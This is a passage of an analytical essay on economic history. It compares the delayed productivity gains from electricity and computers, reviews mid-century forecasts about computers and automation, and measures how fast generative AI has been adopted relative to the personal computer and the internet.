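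David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, explain the delay partly by the value of the old factories. As long as a steam-era building still worked, it did not pay to tear it down for a better layout. Purchased electricity also didn't become much cheaper until after about 1914, and the 1920s were a good time to invest in new plants. The gains were widespread when they came. Productivity grew faster in the 1920s than in the decade before in 13 of 14 major groups of manufacturing industries.

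Higher wages, as well as electricity, contributed to the rise in American factory productivity in the 1920s. Mass immigration from Europe stopped during the First World War, and American laws of 1921 and 1924 kept it low. Hourly industrial wages, relative to the general price level, were 50% to 70% higher after 1920 than a decade earlier. This gave employers a strong reason to use less labour and keep reliable workers, whether or not their factories used electricity. David and Wright think electrification and higher wages reinforced each other.

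Evidence from Britain and Japan makes it less likely that something peculiar to American labour markets caused the surge. Total factor productivity in British manufacturing grew by 0.6% a year before 1914 and 1.9% a year between 1924 and 1937, when British factories were electrifying quickly. In Japan, growth rose from 2.2% a year between 1908 and 1920 to 4.3% in the 1920s. But British wages also jumped after the war, so the comparison does not fully separate the effect of electrification from that of higher wages.

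### Why the gain can come after the halfway mark

David also points out that a cost-saving technology has its largest effect on productivity growth only after it has spread to half of production. Suppose the new method needs a fraction c less labour and capital per unit of output, and accounts for a share s of output. The average requirement is then 1 - cs, and productivity grows at the rate

c × (yearly increase in s) / (1 - cs)

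If s follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, it rises fastest at 50%. The denominator is still shrinking then, so productivity growth peaks slightly later. In an invented example with a saving of 30% and a growth rate r of 0.1, the technology adds about 0.14 percentage points a year to productivity growth when s is 5%, and a maximum of about 0.89 points when s is 54%. The peak effect is about six times as large, although the new method saves the same amount per unit of output throughout.

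In factories the saving itself also grew as unit drive replaced group drive, which would have pushed the peak later still.

David argued that computers in the late 1980s were at about the stage electric motors had reached around 1900. Economists Dale Jorgenson and Kevin Stiroh estimated that computers provided 0.56% of the services American businesses got from all their equipment in 1979, 4.9% in 1985 and 13.8% in 1990. On David's view, Solow made his remark too early to expect computers to have a visible effect on national productivity.

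Many firms also added PCs to their existing mainframes and often used them as terminals, much as factory owners had added motors to the old shafts. David thought PCs had another disadvantage. During the 1970s manufacturers had sold computers designed for particular jobs, such as word processing, but in the 1980s general-purpose PCs replaced many of them. The PCs were more flexible, but users had to learn complicated software and deal with formats, backups and repairs. The total cost of owning a PC could be ten times its purchase price. A letter written on a PC could look better than a typed one but take just as long to produce.

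This account fits the evidence on co-invention from companies that moved off mainframes. It is harder to test for the whole economy because nobody has yearly data on how far offices had reorganised their work.

### Objections to the comparison

By the simplest measures, computers spread faster than electric motors. Motors took 25 years to go from about 0.5% to 38% of factory power, while computers took 18 years to make the same rise as a share of equipment services. Some economists argued that computers were spreading so much faster that the history of motors was irrelevant. David replied that the better comparison was with motors that drove machines on the factory floor, because these did most for productivity. Their share of total horsepower grew by 26.2% a year from 1899 to 1914, about as fast as the computer share grew from 1979 to 1997 (26.4% a year).

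The two growth rates agree to within 0.2 points, but this is probably a coincidence. Jorgenson and Stiroh's figures, as David reports them, stop at 18.4% in 1992, and he extended their trend to get about 38% for 1997. The computer measure also allows for improvements in quality, whereas horsepower does not. David's reply still shows that the speeds may have been comparable.

The economist Jack Triplett objected that computer prices fell far faster than the price of electricity had. David responded with estimates by Daniel Sichel, an economist at the Federal Reserve, of the price of computer services, which combine hardware and software. That price fell by 7.9% a year from 1987 to 1993, close to the 7.0% a year for electricity from 1899 to 1948. Triplett thought Sichel's figure understated the fall. David answered that larger programs used up much of the extra processing power, so a chip that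 was twice as fast did not do twice as much for its user.

Comparing six years of one technology with 49 of another is questionable, as David noted. The price of electricity fell by only 1.3% a year between 1892 and 1902, then by 6.8% a year over the next decade and 10% a year from 1912 to 1920. Computer services were therefore getting cheaper much faster than electricity had at a similar stage. But if the main delay came from rebuilding factories or reorganising offices, cheaper power or computing would have shortened it only partly. Triplett's objection is strongest against the expectation that the two technologies would spread on the same timetable.

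David warned that similar numbers can have different causes, and he did not claim that the two cases had to match. He also warned that the history of the dynamo could not be used to predict when, or even whether, computers would raise productivity growth. The comparison explains why a long delay was possible, but not how long such a delay usually lasts.

### A fast-growing but small input

Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel offered a less dramatic answer in *Computers and Output Growth Revisited* (1994). They argued that computers were too small a part of the nation's capital to have much effect on its growth, however quickly firms bought them. The standard method, growth accounting, estimates the effect of any input as

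contribution to output growth = share of income × growth rate of the input

An input's share of income stands for how much output it produces, on the assumption that it earns about what it contributes. The figures that Sichel published in 1997, which David reports, cover 1987 to 1993. Computer hardware earned about 0.9% of national income and grew by 17% a year, after allowing for quality. Software earned about 0.7% and grew by 15% a year:

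hardware: 0.009 × 17 = 0.15 percentage points a year

software: 0.007 × 15 = 0.11 percentage points a year

Together they added about 0.26 percentage points a year to growth. Labour productivity growth was 2.25 points lower in 1988–96 than in 1950–72, so to close the gap, computers would have needed to make a further contribution nearly nine times as large. Hardware growing by 17% a year would need an income share of about 6% to add one point by itself.

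This is consistent with computers providing 13.8% of equipment services in 1990. That figure is adjusted for the rapid improvement in computers' quality, and it excludes buildings and also labour, which earns most of the nation's income.

The weak point of growth accounting here is its assumption that computers earn only a normal return. In the 1990s several studies of large companies found that computers seemed to earn much more than other capital. One reason is that a computer loses value quickly and must earn enough to cover the loss. But firms that invested heavily in computers also tended to employ more educated workers, train them and reorganise their work. When researchers took these investments into account, most of the extra return disappeared. The gains came from the computers and the other investments together, so growth accounting that counts only hardware and software would have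 missed part of both the cost and the benefit.

The argument about size explains well why computers did not raise growth much before the 1990s, but it can't explain why total factor productivity growth had collapsed in the first place. David made this objection, and it is correct. But slow reorganisation can't explain the collapse either, unless the reorganisation was itself disruptive enough to lower measured output.

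### Output that the statistics may have missed

Productivity may have grown faster than the statistics showed. To measure real output, statisticians divide the value of sales by a price index. If the index overstates inflation, measured output growth will be too low. In 1996 a commission led by the economist Michael Boskin concluded that the American consumer price index overstated the rise in the cost of living by about 1.1 percentage points a year.

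An error of that size would not remove the slowdown. David and the economist Moses Abramovitz estimated that total factor productivity grew by 1.43% a year from 1929 to 1966 and 0.04% a year from 1966 to 1989. David calculated that correcting the later figure for overstated inflation would raise it to between 0.64% and 1.14%, still below the earlier rate. This correction also assumes that the price indexes were accurate before 1966, which nobody has shown. If they overstated inflation by the same amount in both periods, measured growth would be too low in both, and the difference between them would not change.

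Mismeasurement can therefore explain a slowdown only if it became worse. The economist Zvi Griliches suggested that it had, because the economy was shifting towards industries whose output is hard to define, such as finance, trade, construction and other services. Their average share of private output rose from 49.6% in 1947–69 to 59.7% in 1969–90, but this shift accounted for less than 12% of the slowdown in labour productivity. David and Abramovitz got almost the same result from a deliberately extreme assumption, that prices in these industries rose by 1.6 points a year less than the official figures showed. On that assumption, a shift of ten percentage points towards them would hide only about another 0.16 points of growth a year (0.10 × 1.6).

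New products are a more plausible source of error, because computers helped firms introduce them. Statisticians often add a product to a price index only after it sells widely, so they miss the steep fall in its price just after launch. David estimated that new products rose from about 9% of the goods stocked by an average American supermarket in the mid-1970s to about 46% in 1992, assuming that shops took half of the new products on offer. But many of these were presumably new flavours or packages of familiar goods that added little value for shoppers, and supermarkets are only part of the economy.

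Some benefits of computers were not fully measured. Airline customers could book by telephone at any hour, but this convenience barely appeared in the output statistics. The time that companies spent training staff and reorganising counted as a cost, but the knowledge they gained did not count as output. Computers therefore contributed more than the official figures show, but none of the estimates makes these omissions large enough to account for most of the slowdown.

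### The revival after 1995

In *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s* (2000), Oliner and Sichel found that American labour productivity grew about one percentage point a year faster in the second half of the 1990s than in the first. They credited information technology with about two-thirds of the improvement. Part of its contribution came from businesses using more computers, and part from computer and chip makers becoming more efficient.

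The result fits their earlier argument well. Under the same method, computers had a small role when they earned a small share of income and a larger one after businesses had bought many more. The increase can be explained without a sudden improvement in how well firms used computers. The economist Robert Gordon was more sceptical, arguing in 2000 that, after allowing for the economic boom, productivity growth had not accelerated outside the manufacture of computers and other durable goods.

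Gordon's argument matters for David's explanation because, if offices had finally learned to use computers well, total factor productivity should have risen in the industries that bought them, not only in those that made them. By 2000 the evidence for this was weak. The timing fits David's account, since about half of American workers used a computer by 1997, but it fits an explanation based on the growing stock of computers equally well. The best evidence for slow reorganisation still comes from studies of individual companies, where researchers could observe training and changes in work as well as the computers.

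The revival also weakens the claim that bad statistics had been hiding productivity gains all along. Official figures showed faster growth even though services were still growing as a share of the economy and new products kept arriving, both of which make output hard to measure. Mismeasurement may still have made the revival look smaller than it was.

Of the four explanations, the small share of computers in national income has the most direct support for the years before 1995. Slow reorganisation helps explain why that share took so long to grow, because firms had little reason to buy more computers until they knew how to use them profitably. Neither explanation fully accounts for the slowdown that began around 1970.

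### Whether the delay has become shorter

In *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2004), the economic historian Nicholas Crafts used growth accounting and found that steam added little to British productivity growth before 1830. Its greatest effect came about a century after James Watt's engine, in the period after 1850 when high-pressure designs made steam engines much more economical.

The table compares that delay with those for electricity and computers. Each delay in the table ends when the period of strongest growth begins, so the figure for steam is less than a century.

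| Technology and country | Clock starts with | Strong productivity effect begins | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | Watt's patent (1769) | 1850 | 81 |
| Electricity, United States | Edison's central stations (1881) | 1919 | 38 |
| Computers, United States | UNIVAC I (1951) | 1995 | 44 |
| Computers, United States | First microprocessor (1971) | 1995 | 24 |

The delay was much shorter for electricity than for steam. Whether it shortened again for computers depends on the starting date. Edison's stations and UNIVAC I are the more similar starting points, because both mark roughly when customers could first buy the technology. Measured from those points, the delay did not shorten. Counting from the microprocessor gives a delay of 24 years, but leaves out two decades when businesses were already learning to use computers.

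Comparing the size of the gains gives stronger evidence for faster progress. In *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (2002), Crafts compared steam in Britain with electricity and information technology in the United States. He found that information technology was already making a relatively large contribution to American growth before 1995, and suggested that the real puzzle was why people had expected more.

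Three technologies in two countries are too few to establish a trend. The delay for the same technology also varied between countries. David and Wright report that Japanese cotton mills were using electric motors by 1903, and that by 1930 Japanese factories were more electrified than American ones. Japan could borrow methods that Americans had spent decades working out, and many of its small workshops had no steam engines to replace.

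## What people forecast for computers at the time

Between 1945 and 1980, scientists, salesmen, economists and journalists often underestimated how many computers the world would need and expected computers to take over human work too soon. But one official forecast of the job market was accurate to within about a percentage point, and the most famous underestimate is probably a misquotation.

### How many machines the world would need

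In 1946 Sir Charles Darwin, a grandson of the naturalist and head of Britain's National Physical Laboratory, thought it very possible that one machine could solve every problem the country had for it (quoted in Sciencebase's *Predictive text*, 2015). Alan Turing had just given the laboratory a design for a computer, with an estimated cost of £11,200.

The physicist Douglas Hartree was nearly as cautious. In 1950 he counted one computer in Cambridge, one in Manchester and one at Darwin's laboratory, and supposed that Scotland ought to have one too, according to the LEO Computers Society's *Douglas Hartree*. By 1965 Britain had roughly 1,400 computers. Hartree's estimate seems to have left out office work, although the Cambridge machine he counted was the model for LEO, the office computer of the catering firm Lyons.

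Cohen (1998), in *Howard Aiken on the number of computers needed for the nation*, found documentary evidence that Aiken, who designed Harvard's early calculating machines, once said one or two computers would be enough for the United States. Aiken was talking about a special kind of use, not forecasting how many computers would be installed. Writers often quote him as saying that a handful would serve the entire country, with the number varying from two to ten.

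Such low numbers made some sense for scientific calculation. Lord Bowden, who had sold some of the first commercial computers in Britain, said in a House of Lords debate that the computers of 1950 were about 300 times as fast as good calculators before the war. On that figure, three machines could do the arithmetic of about 900 people. Anyone who expected the country's need for calculation to stay about the same had little reason to build more than three. Bowden also recalled (Hansard, 1966) trying to sell a computer to Britain's atomic energy authorities in about 1952. They offered to buy one if the makers could build half a dozen and sell four abroad.

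The best-known forecast of this kind has much weaker evidence behind it. Lists of failed predictions, such as the University of Cape Town's *I think there is a world market for maybe five computers*, attribute the words in that title to Thomas Watson, the head of IBM, in 1943. Other versions give the date as 1958 or credit his son. The IEEE Computer Society calls the quotation "probably apocryphal". IBM's explanation, which the *Yale Book of Quotations* reproduces and Freakonomics cites, is a remark Thomas Watson Jr. made to IBM's stockholders in April 1953. He told them that the company had taken its plans for the 701 to some 20 potential customers, expecting five orders, and had come home with 18. He was describing one sales trip for one model, and his point was that IBM had underestimated demand. According to History of Computer Communications, customers paid the rent even after production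 costs forced IBM to double the planned amount, to Watson's "total amazement".

IBM's sales forecasts are better evidence than the famous remarks because they gave a number for a definite product. IBM says its executives expected to sell only about 50 units of its 650 model. By mid-1955 more than 75 were running and IBM expected to deliver over 700 more in the next few years, according to History of Information's *The IBM 650 "Magnetic Drum Data Processing Machine"*. That revised forecast was also too low. The 1401 drew more than 5,200 orders in its first five weeks, more than IBM had projected for the machine's whole life. IBM's forecasting department had approved the 1401 only a few months before the launch, according to the Computer History Museum.

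| IBM forecast | Expected | Outcome | Outcome divided by forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 701, orders from the sales trip | 5 | 18 | 3.6 |
| 650, original forecast | About 50 | Nearly 2,000 | About 40 |
| 650, revised in mid-1955 | More than 775 | Nearly 2,000 | Up to 2.6 |
| 1401, whole life | Fewer than 5,200 | More than 10,000 by the mid-1960s | At least 1.9 |

By 1965, forecasts were no longer clearly too low. TIME reported that American manufacturers would put at least 8,000 more computers into operation that year. If the number of American mainframes grew at a steady rate between 1960 and 1965, it rose by about 5,900 in the final year. Exports and replacements for old machines could explain the difference, so the forecast was either about right or somewhat high.

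IBM's successes may also give too favourable a picture of demand, since a company has more reason to retell successes like the 650 than failures. IBM withdrew its 7030, or Stretch, from sale in 1961 because the machine ran well below its promised speed, and delivered fewer than ten.

### Managers and thinking machines

In November 1958 Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler published *Management in the 1980s* in the *Harvard Business Review*. They predicted that computers and management science would reduce the number of middle managers, and that top managers would do more of the planning and innovating. Seven years later, *The Cybernated Generation*, a TIME cover story on computers, predicted without giving a date that computers would take many middle managers' jobs, because many management decisions were routine enough for a machine.

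For about 25 years, little published evidence supported Leavitt and Whisler's forecast. Then, in the 1980s, many large American companies cut middle managers, roughly when the two had predicted. But recession, takeovers and foreign competition were also pushing companies to cut costs. Later studies found that computers were associated with fewer middle managers in some firms and more in others. The forecast was partly right about the outcome, but the evidence that computers caused it is mixed.

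Herbert Simon of Carnegie Tech made bolder predictions. In 1958 he and Allen Newell wrote that research on human thinking would soon bring computers into the core of a manager's work, the exercise of judgement. They also predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but no computer beat a reigning world chess champion in a match until 1997. In 1960 Simon wrote that machines would be technically able to replace people in every function of an organisation in much less than 25 years. In his book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), he predicted that within twenty years they would be capable of any work a man could do. These last two deadlines had passed by 1985, when computers could not run an organisation or do most jobs.

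Simon forecast what machines would be able to do, but he did not expect this to cause mass unemployment. He argued from comparative advantage, the principle that each worker or machine should be given the tasks it does relatively cheaply. Even if machines could do everything, firms would still have a reason to employ people where the machines' advantage was smallest. This argument remains untested because his technical forecast failed.

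The mathematician Richard Bellman, of the RAND Corporation research institute, described the machines more accurately. He told TIME that a computer could calculate a trajectory to the moon but could not look at two faces and tell which was male. Yet he too expected large effects on employment. In his short paper *On the explosion of automation* (1964), he wrote that automation would remove many jobs from industry and that the people who lost them would need retraining. He may have been right about particular jobs, but American manufacturing employment rose from about 17.3 million that year to more than 19 million in 1979.

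### Whether there would be enough work

In March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution, whose members included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal, sent a memorandum to President Lyndon Johnson. The committee used the word "cybernation" for the combination of computers and self-regulating machines. It argued that cybernation would allow almost unlimited production with less and less human labour. Since most people got their income from a job, the committee wanted the government to guarantee everyone an income whether they worked or not.

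Not everyone who worried about cybernation agreed. The social psychologist Donald Michael wrote in The New York Review of Books that he had deliberately chosen "disrupt" rather than "unemploy", because many people would keep their jobs but find them radically changed. He also did not expect such an early stage of cybernation to show up in the crude statistics then available. He may have been right, but by his argument, low unemployment in the 1960s could not count against the forecast.

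Journalists reported more specific numbers. According to TIME, the government estimated that automation caused some 35,000 Americans to lose or change their jobs each week. That is about 1.8 million a year, or 2.6% of those employed at the time, not counting the jobs that opened elsewhere. The most radical forecasters in TIME expected that as little as 2% of the workforce would eventually have jobs. TIME's 1966 essay *The Futurists* cited an estimate that only 10% of the population would be working by 2000, compared with 40% at the time. It also quoted John Fisher of Tempo, General Electric's research group, who expected that there would not be enough work to go around by 1984. The share of Americans with a job instead rose to nearly half by 2000.

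In *The Computer in Your Future*, Ware (1967) forecast that retraining would become a way of life for everyone except people who retired before 1972. Five years was much too short, since even in 1984 only about a quarter of American workers used a computer on the job.

Congress had already asked for a more careful forecast. In 1964 it set up the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress, with 14 members from business, unions and universities. They included Robert Solow, who would make his remark about the productivity statistics in 1987, and Thomas Watson Jr. of IBM, who took no part in recommendations involving computers because his company sold them. In *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), the commission rejected the idea that the country was about to produce so much that jobs would become obsolete. It found that technical change had sped up, but saw no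 sharp break with the past and expected none in the next decade.

The commission's reasoning began with a piece of arithmetic. Unemployment falls only if

growth of output > growth of output per hour + growth of the labour force - yearly fall in hours worked

Output per hour was growing by about 2.8% a year and working hours were falling by 0.3% to 0.4% a year. The labour force was about to grow by 1.9% a year, so output had to grow by more than about 4.4% a year to reduce unemployment. If it grew more slowly, people would lose work even though technology was advancing at its usual pace, but the government could prevent this by increasing demand.

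Recent experience supported the argument. Unemployment fell after a tax cut in early 1964 raised spending, and it fell most among the least educated. In 1965 the rate dropped from 7.6% to 5.9% for workers with eight years of schooling or less, and only from 1.5% to 1.4% for college graduates. If automation had left unskilled workers with nothing useful to do, extra spending should not have brought so many of them back to work.

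The commission also had the Bureau of Labor Statistics project the job market of 1975. The last column of the table gives the results of the government's household survey for that year, after small changes in its age range and job categories.

| Share of employed people (%) | 1964 | Projected for 1975 | Actual 1975 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional and technical workers | 12.2 | 14.9 | 15.0 |
| Managers and proprietors, except farm | 10.6 | 10.4 | 10.5 |
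| Clerical workers | 15.2 | 16.5 | 17.8 |
| Sales workers | 6.3 | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| Blue-collar workers | 36.3 | 33.7 | 33.0 |
| Service workers | 13.2 | 14.1 | 13.7 |
| Farm workers | 6.3 | 3.9 | 3.5 |

The Bureau's largest error was for clerical workers, whose jobs seemed among the most exposed to computers. It expected their number to rise from 10.7 million to 14.6 million, but the number reached about 15.1 million. Total employment was about 85 million, below the projected 88.7 million, mainly because a recession had pushed unemployment to 8.5%. With the 3% unemployment the Bureau had assumed, about 90 million people would have had jobs.

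The Bureau mostly extended post-war trends, adjusting for technical changes already under way, and few clerks used a computer directly before 1975, so its success does not show that it understood computers especially well. The commission was less accurate about speed. It thought a major discovery might need 14 years to reach commercial use and perhaps another five to have a large effect on the economy. Computers reached customers about six years after ENIAC, but then took more than forty more years to produce a clear rise in national productivity growth. Howard Bowen, the chairman, wrote that the fast post-war growth in productivity might continue or accelerate over the next decade, but it slowed sharply after 1972.

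### The office of the future

By the mid-1970s forecasters were paying more attention to screens and electronic documents. In a June 1975 *Business Week* article called "The Office of the Future", George Pake, who ran Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, said he expected to have a screen and keyboard on his desk by 1995 and to use them to call up his files and messages. This was a good forecast, since about two-thirds of American office workers used a computer by 1993.

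In the same article, the consultant Vincent Giuliano expected businesses to be using less paper by 1980 and handling most records electronically by 1990. Instead, office paper use kept rising through the 1990s, partly because computers and cheap printers made documents so easy to produce. Giuliano's forecast required people to give up an old habit once they had the new equipment, whereas Pake had predicted just the equipment.

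Suppliers also exaggerated the savings. In the late 1970s the Butler Cox Foundation observed that they promoted word processors mainly as a way to make typists and secretaries more productive, although these workers made up only a small part of office costs. If typing were 10% of an office's costs and word processors let typists produce a third more, the office could cut its total costs by about 2.5%, before paying for the machines. In the mid-1980s the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) still estimated that about 45 million Americans worked in offices.

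### Where the pattern fails

Darwin and Hartree's mistake looks like the opposite of the one made by the people who predicted mass unemployment, but the two may have had the same cause. Darwin and Hartree seem to have treated the amount of calculation a country needed as roughly fixed, so they thought it would need fewer machines if each one was faster. The Triple Revolution committee treated the amount of work to do in much the same way, and expected more capable machines to leave less of it for people. In both cases, people found new uses for what had become cheaper.

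The economist Yale Brozen told TIME that half the population had farmed seventy years earlier and only 7% still did, yet society had found uses for everyone else. Economist Writing Every Day's *Automation report from 1958* (2022) quotes a government study that predicted the number of programmers would keep growing over the long run because offices with many records would want cheaper processing and more timely reports for managers, which is largely what happened.

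Other forecasts were partly right. In 1967 the futurist Herman Kahn listed 100 innovations likely by 2000, including home computers and pocket telephones, but also programmed dreams and artificial moons to light large areas at night. He also thought Americans might have a "catastrophic" amount of leisure by then. Bowden expected computers to find relevant statutes and cases for lawyers, and the Lexis database began offering American lawyers such a service in 1973. He hoped they would also check whether a country's laws were consistent with one another, which proved much harder. Joseph Froomkin, an economist at IBM, expected automation to bring a 20-hour working week, but he allowed perhaps a century from 1965, so his forecast is not yet due.

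The pattern also depends on which forecasts people remember. Confident mistakes make better anecdotes than sound projections of clerical employment, and some of the anecdotes are unfair. The University of Cape Town's list includes *Popular Mechanics* suggesting in 1949 that future computers might weigh only 1.5 tons. The lightest version of the IBM 1401 weighed about that much in 1960, so the magazine was right for at least a decade. The list also includes a claim by Ken Olsen, the founder of Digital Equipment Corporation, that there was no reason anyone would want a computer at home. Olsen later explained that he had meant a computer that would run the house.

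Half a century after its 1965 cover story, TIME reviewed the story's predictions and gave credit to the dissenters who had expected new jobs to replace the old ones. It also judged that it had been right to predict that computers would become as close to everyday life as the telephone. Few forecasters have reviewed a whole set of their predictions like this. Without many more such reviews, nobody can say how often people in these decades were wrong about computers, though some of their errors were very large.

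## How fast AI is being adopted, measured against the personal computer

In late 2024 about a quarter of American workers used generative AI for their jobs, almost the same share as used a computer at work in 1984. Generative AI is software, such as ChatGPT, that produces text, images, audio or video on request. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024), in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, compared the two technologies by asking workers about AI in nearly the same words the Census Bureau had used about computers.

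### What the survey asked

The economists asked their questions in the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64 that follows the structure of the Current Population Survey. Respondents come from a commercial panel of about 15 million people. The panel is not a random sample, so the survey firm targets its invitations to match the population by age, sex, education, income and other traits. The economists weight the answers to match government figures on employment and occupation. The main results combine waves from August and November 2024, with nearly 7,000 employed respondents.

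Respondents first read a definition of generative AI, with ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney as examples, and said whether they had heard of it. About a quarter had not and skipped the remaining questions. Employed people who had heard of it answered, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" A separate question covered use outside work.

People who answer online surveys may be keener on AI than other people. A second online panel gave almost the same share of workers using AI (27.1%, compared with 26.5%), but it could have had the same bias. The Pew Research Center's survey is a better check because it recruited respondents by postal address and included people without internet access. In February 2024, 27% of adults under 65 told Pew they had used ChatGPT. Bick and colleagues found 29% later that year, so their sample does not look badly skewed.

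The economists also had to choose a starting date for each technology, and they used the first mass-market product. They dated computers from the IBM PC of August 1981, the first computer to sell more than a million units. They dated the internet from April 1995, when the National Science Foundation retired its own network and opened the internet to commercial traffic, and generative AI from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They note in a footnote that they based these choices partly on ChatGPT's answers to the same question.

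| Share using the technology | Generative AI, late 2024 (year 2) | Computers, 1984 (year 3) |
|---|---|---|
| For work, among employed people | 26.5% | 25% |
| Outside work, among all adults under 65 | 34% | 5% |
| Either | 39.6% | 20% |

Graduates were about twice as likely as other workers to use AI, as they had been with computers, and occupations that took up computers early tended to take up AI early too. But AI use varied less between occupations. Between 15% and 50% of workers used AI in every broad occupational group, whereas computer use in 1984 was above 50% in three groups and below 10% in two. Men were more likely than women to use AI at work, the reverse of the pattern for computers.

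### How the claim changed

The September 2024 version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* concluded that Americans had adopted generative AI faster than the PC or the internet. By January 2025, the paper's revised abstract reported that overall adoption had been faster than for either technology, but that adoption at work had only been as fast as the PC's.

The change came mostly from separating use at work from use at home. The St. Louis Fed's post *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), which presented the first results, put work use at 28.1% in August 2024, already close to the 1984 figure for computers. Its graph, however, compared combined use at work and at home, and the title did not mention home use until the bank added the words "and home" on October 10. The first claim was correct for total use but easy to misread as being about offices.

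The October 2025 revision of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* estimates that 27% of workers in late 2024 had used AI for their job in the previous week, rather than the 23% given in the earlier version. The table shows the share who use AI for work at all, from Bick, Blandin and Deming's quarterly series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*.

| Quarter | Share of workers using generative AI for work |
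|---|---|
| 2024, third | 33.3% |
| 2024, fourth | 31.0% |
| 2025, first | 32.7% |
| 2025, second | 35.1% |
| 2025, third | 37.4% |
| 2025, fourth | 40.7% |
| 2026, first | 43.4% |
| 2026, second | 45.2% |

The average for the last two quarters of 2024 is now about 32%, compared with 26.5% when first published. On the new figures, AI was clearly ahead of computers at work after two years, but the October 2025 abstract still cautiously describes it as equally fast, which understates the survey's result.

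### Moving the start dates

The IBM PC is a late starting point for measuring the adoption of personal computers. Bick and colleagues acknowledge that three popular models came out in 1977 and that counting from then would make PC adoption look slower. The Altair kit came out even earlier, in 1975. But anyone who moves the PC's start back to machines for enthusiasts should consider doing the same for AI. OpenAI released GPT-2, a language model that preceded ChatGPT, in February 2019, mainly for researchers.

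The next table shows how long each technology took to reach 25% and then 45% of workers. For computers, the 25% date is the October 1984 survey. The 45% date is mid-1993, which assumes steady growth between the 1989 and 1993 surveys. The AI series starts at 33%, so the AI figures for reaching 25% are upper limits.

| Clock starts with | Years to a quarter of workers | Years to 45% of workers |
|---|---|---|
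| Altair kit (January 1975) | 9.8 | 18.5 |
| Apple II and its rivals (1977) | About 7 | About 16 |
| IBM PC (August 1981) | 3.2 | 11.9 |
| GPT-2 (February 2019) | Under 5.5 | 7.3 |
| ChatGPT (November 2022) | Under 1.7 | 3.5 |

AI reached 45% of workers sooner than computers did for every pair of these starting dates, even GPT-2 and the IBM PC, the pair least favourable to AI. With that pair, however, AI may have taken longer than computers to reach a quarter of workers.

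Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment*, a 2025 analysis by a research group that tracks trends in AI, also considers when to start counting. It notes that starting with GPT-3, released in 2020, would add only about two years to the time AI took to spread. Counting all language models as one technology would extend the history to several decades, but Epoch AI thinks models before about 2020 were too weak for this to be a sensible start.

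Another comparison does not need start dates. The share of workers using a computer took almost four years to rise from 36.8% in October 1989 to 45.2% around the middle of 1993. AI use made the same rise in about ten months, between July 2025 and May 2026. This is stronger evidence that AI is spreading faster than computers did, because it depends only on the survey answers.

### From breakthrough to product to standard

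*AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) uses a longer timeline with three stages. A breakthrough shows that a technology can work, a first usable product follows, and then one product becomes the mass standard. For AI, the paper treats AlexNet, a program that greatly improved image recognition in 2012, as the breakthrough.

| Technology | Breakthrough | First usable product | Mass standard | Breakthrough to product | Product to standard |
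|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Edison's lamp and first New York power station (1879–82) | Niagara transmission line (1896) | None given | 14 years | – |
| Computing | Microprocessor (1971) | Apple II and its rivals (1977) | IBM PC (1981) | 6 years | 4 years |
| AI | AlexNet (2012) | GPT-2 (2019) | ChatGPT (2022) | 6 years | 3.7 years |

Esposito and Zhang conclude that the interval from breakthrough to first usable product has shortened since electricity, and that the interval from product to standard has stayed at about four years. Both conclusions depend heavily on which dates are used. Edison's New York station was already selling electricity in 1882, so it could count as the first usable product. That would make the first interval for electricity three years from the lamp, shorter than for computing or AI. For AI, the breakthrough could just as well be the transformer, the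 design behind modern language models, published in 2017. GPT-3 followed three years later. The four-year interval from product to standard rests on only two cases, and measuring from GPT-3 instead of GPT-2 would cut it to a little over two years for AI.

The choice of start date also changes the comparison with the internet. The share of workers using the internet on the job was 16% in 1997, 26% in 2000 and 42% in 2001, a little over six years after the internet opened to commerce. AI took 7.3 years to reach 45% counting from GPT-2, which makes the two look about equally fast, but AI was much faster counting from ChatGPT. Internet use at work also rose by 16 points between 2000 and 2001, more than AI use has risen in any year so far, although the two internet figures come from different publications and a change in the question may explain part of the jump.

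### Terminals, and machines already on the desk

The 1984 figure for computers includes many people who used terminals rather than PCs, since workplaces had PCs for at most 8.5% of their white-collar staff. Even if two people shared each PC, only about a tenth of all workers could have used one.

Bick and colleagues count all computer users, including those on terminals, but measure adoption from the PC's introduction. Counting only PC users would lower the 1984 share from 25% to perhaps 10%. Including terminal users would require a start date no later than the 1960s, when airline clerks began using terminals. Either correction would widen AI's lead over computers in speed of adoption.

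Trying AI cost much less than buying a PC. Even the most basic IBM PC cost more than $1,500, so an employer needed to expect a substantial benefit before buying one for each clerk. Someone who tried ChatGPT in 2024 usually had a computer or phone already and could use a free version. For this reason, Bick and colleagues accept that equal adoption at work does not imply equal benefit. They add that low cost may also let AI spread faster, though part of that speed comes from forty years of spending on computers and networks.

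For this reason the internet is a better comparison than the PC. By 1995 many office workers had a computer, and connecting it to the internet cost an employer much less than buying a new one. The evidence that AI has spread faster at work than the internet did is weaker than the evidence that it has spread faster than the PC.

AI companies have used the stronger version of the claim. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025), published by the AI company Anthropic, describes AI's adoption speed as unprecedented. It cites a Gallup poll in which 40% of American employees used AI at work, up from 20% two years earlier, and notes that the PC took 20 years after 1981 to reach most homes. This compares AI use at work with the spread of PCs in homes. Computer use at work reached 40% around 1991, about ten years after the IBM PC was released. AI has still spread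 faster, but by less than the comparison with homes suggests.

### Widespread but shallow

Adoption rates give equal weight to a person who asks ChatGPT to reword one email a month and a programmer who works with AI all day. In the 2024 surveys, 34% of those who used AI for work had done so on every workday of the previous week, 52% on some workdays and 14% not at all. Only 9% of all workers had used it every workday that week. On the days they used it, about a third of users spent an hour or more with it and a fifth spent less than 15 minutes.

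No equivalent figures exist for computers in 1984. A bank teller at a terminal probably used it every day, so the quarter of workers who used computers then may have used them more heavily than the quarter who used AI did forty years later.

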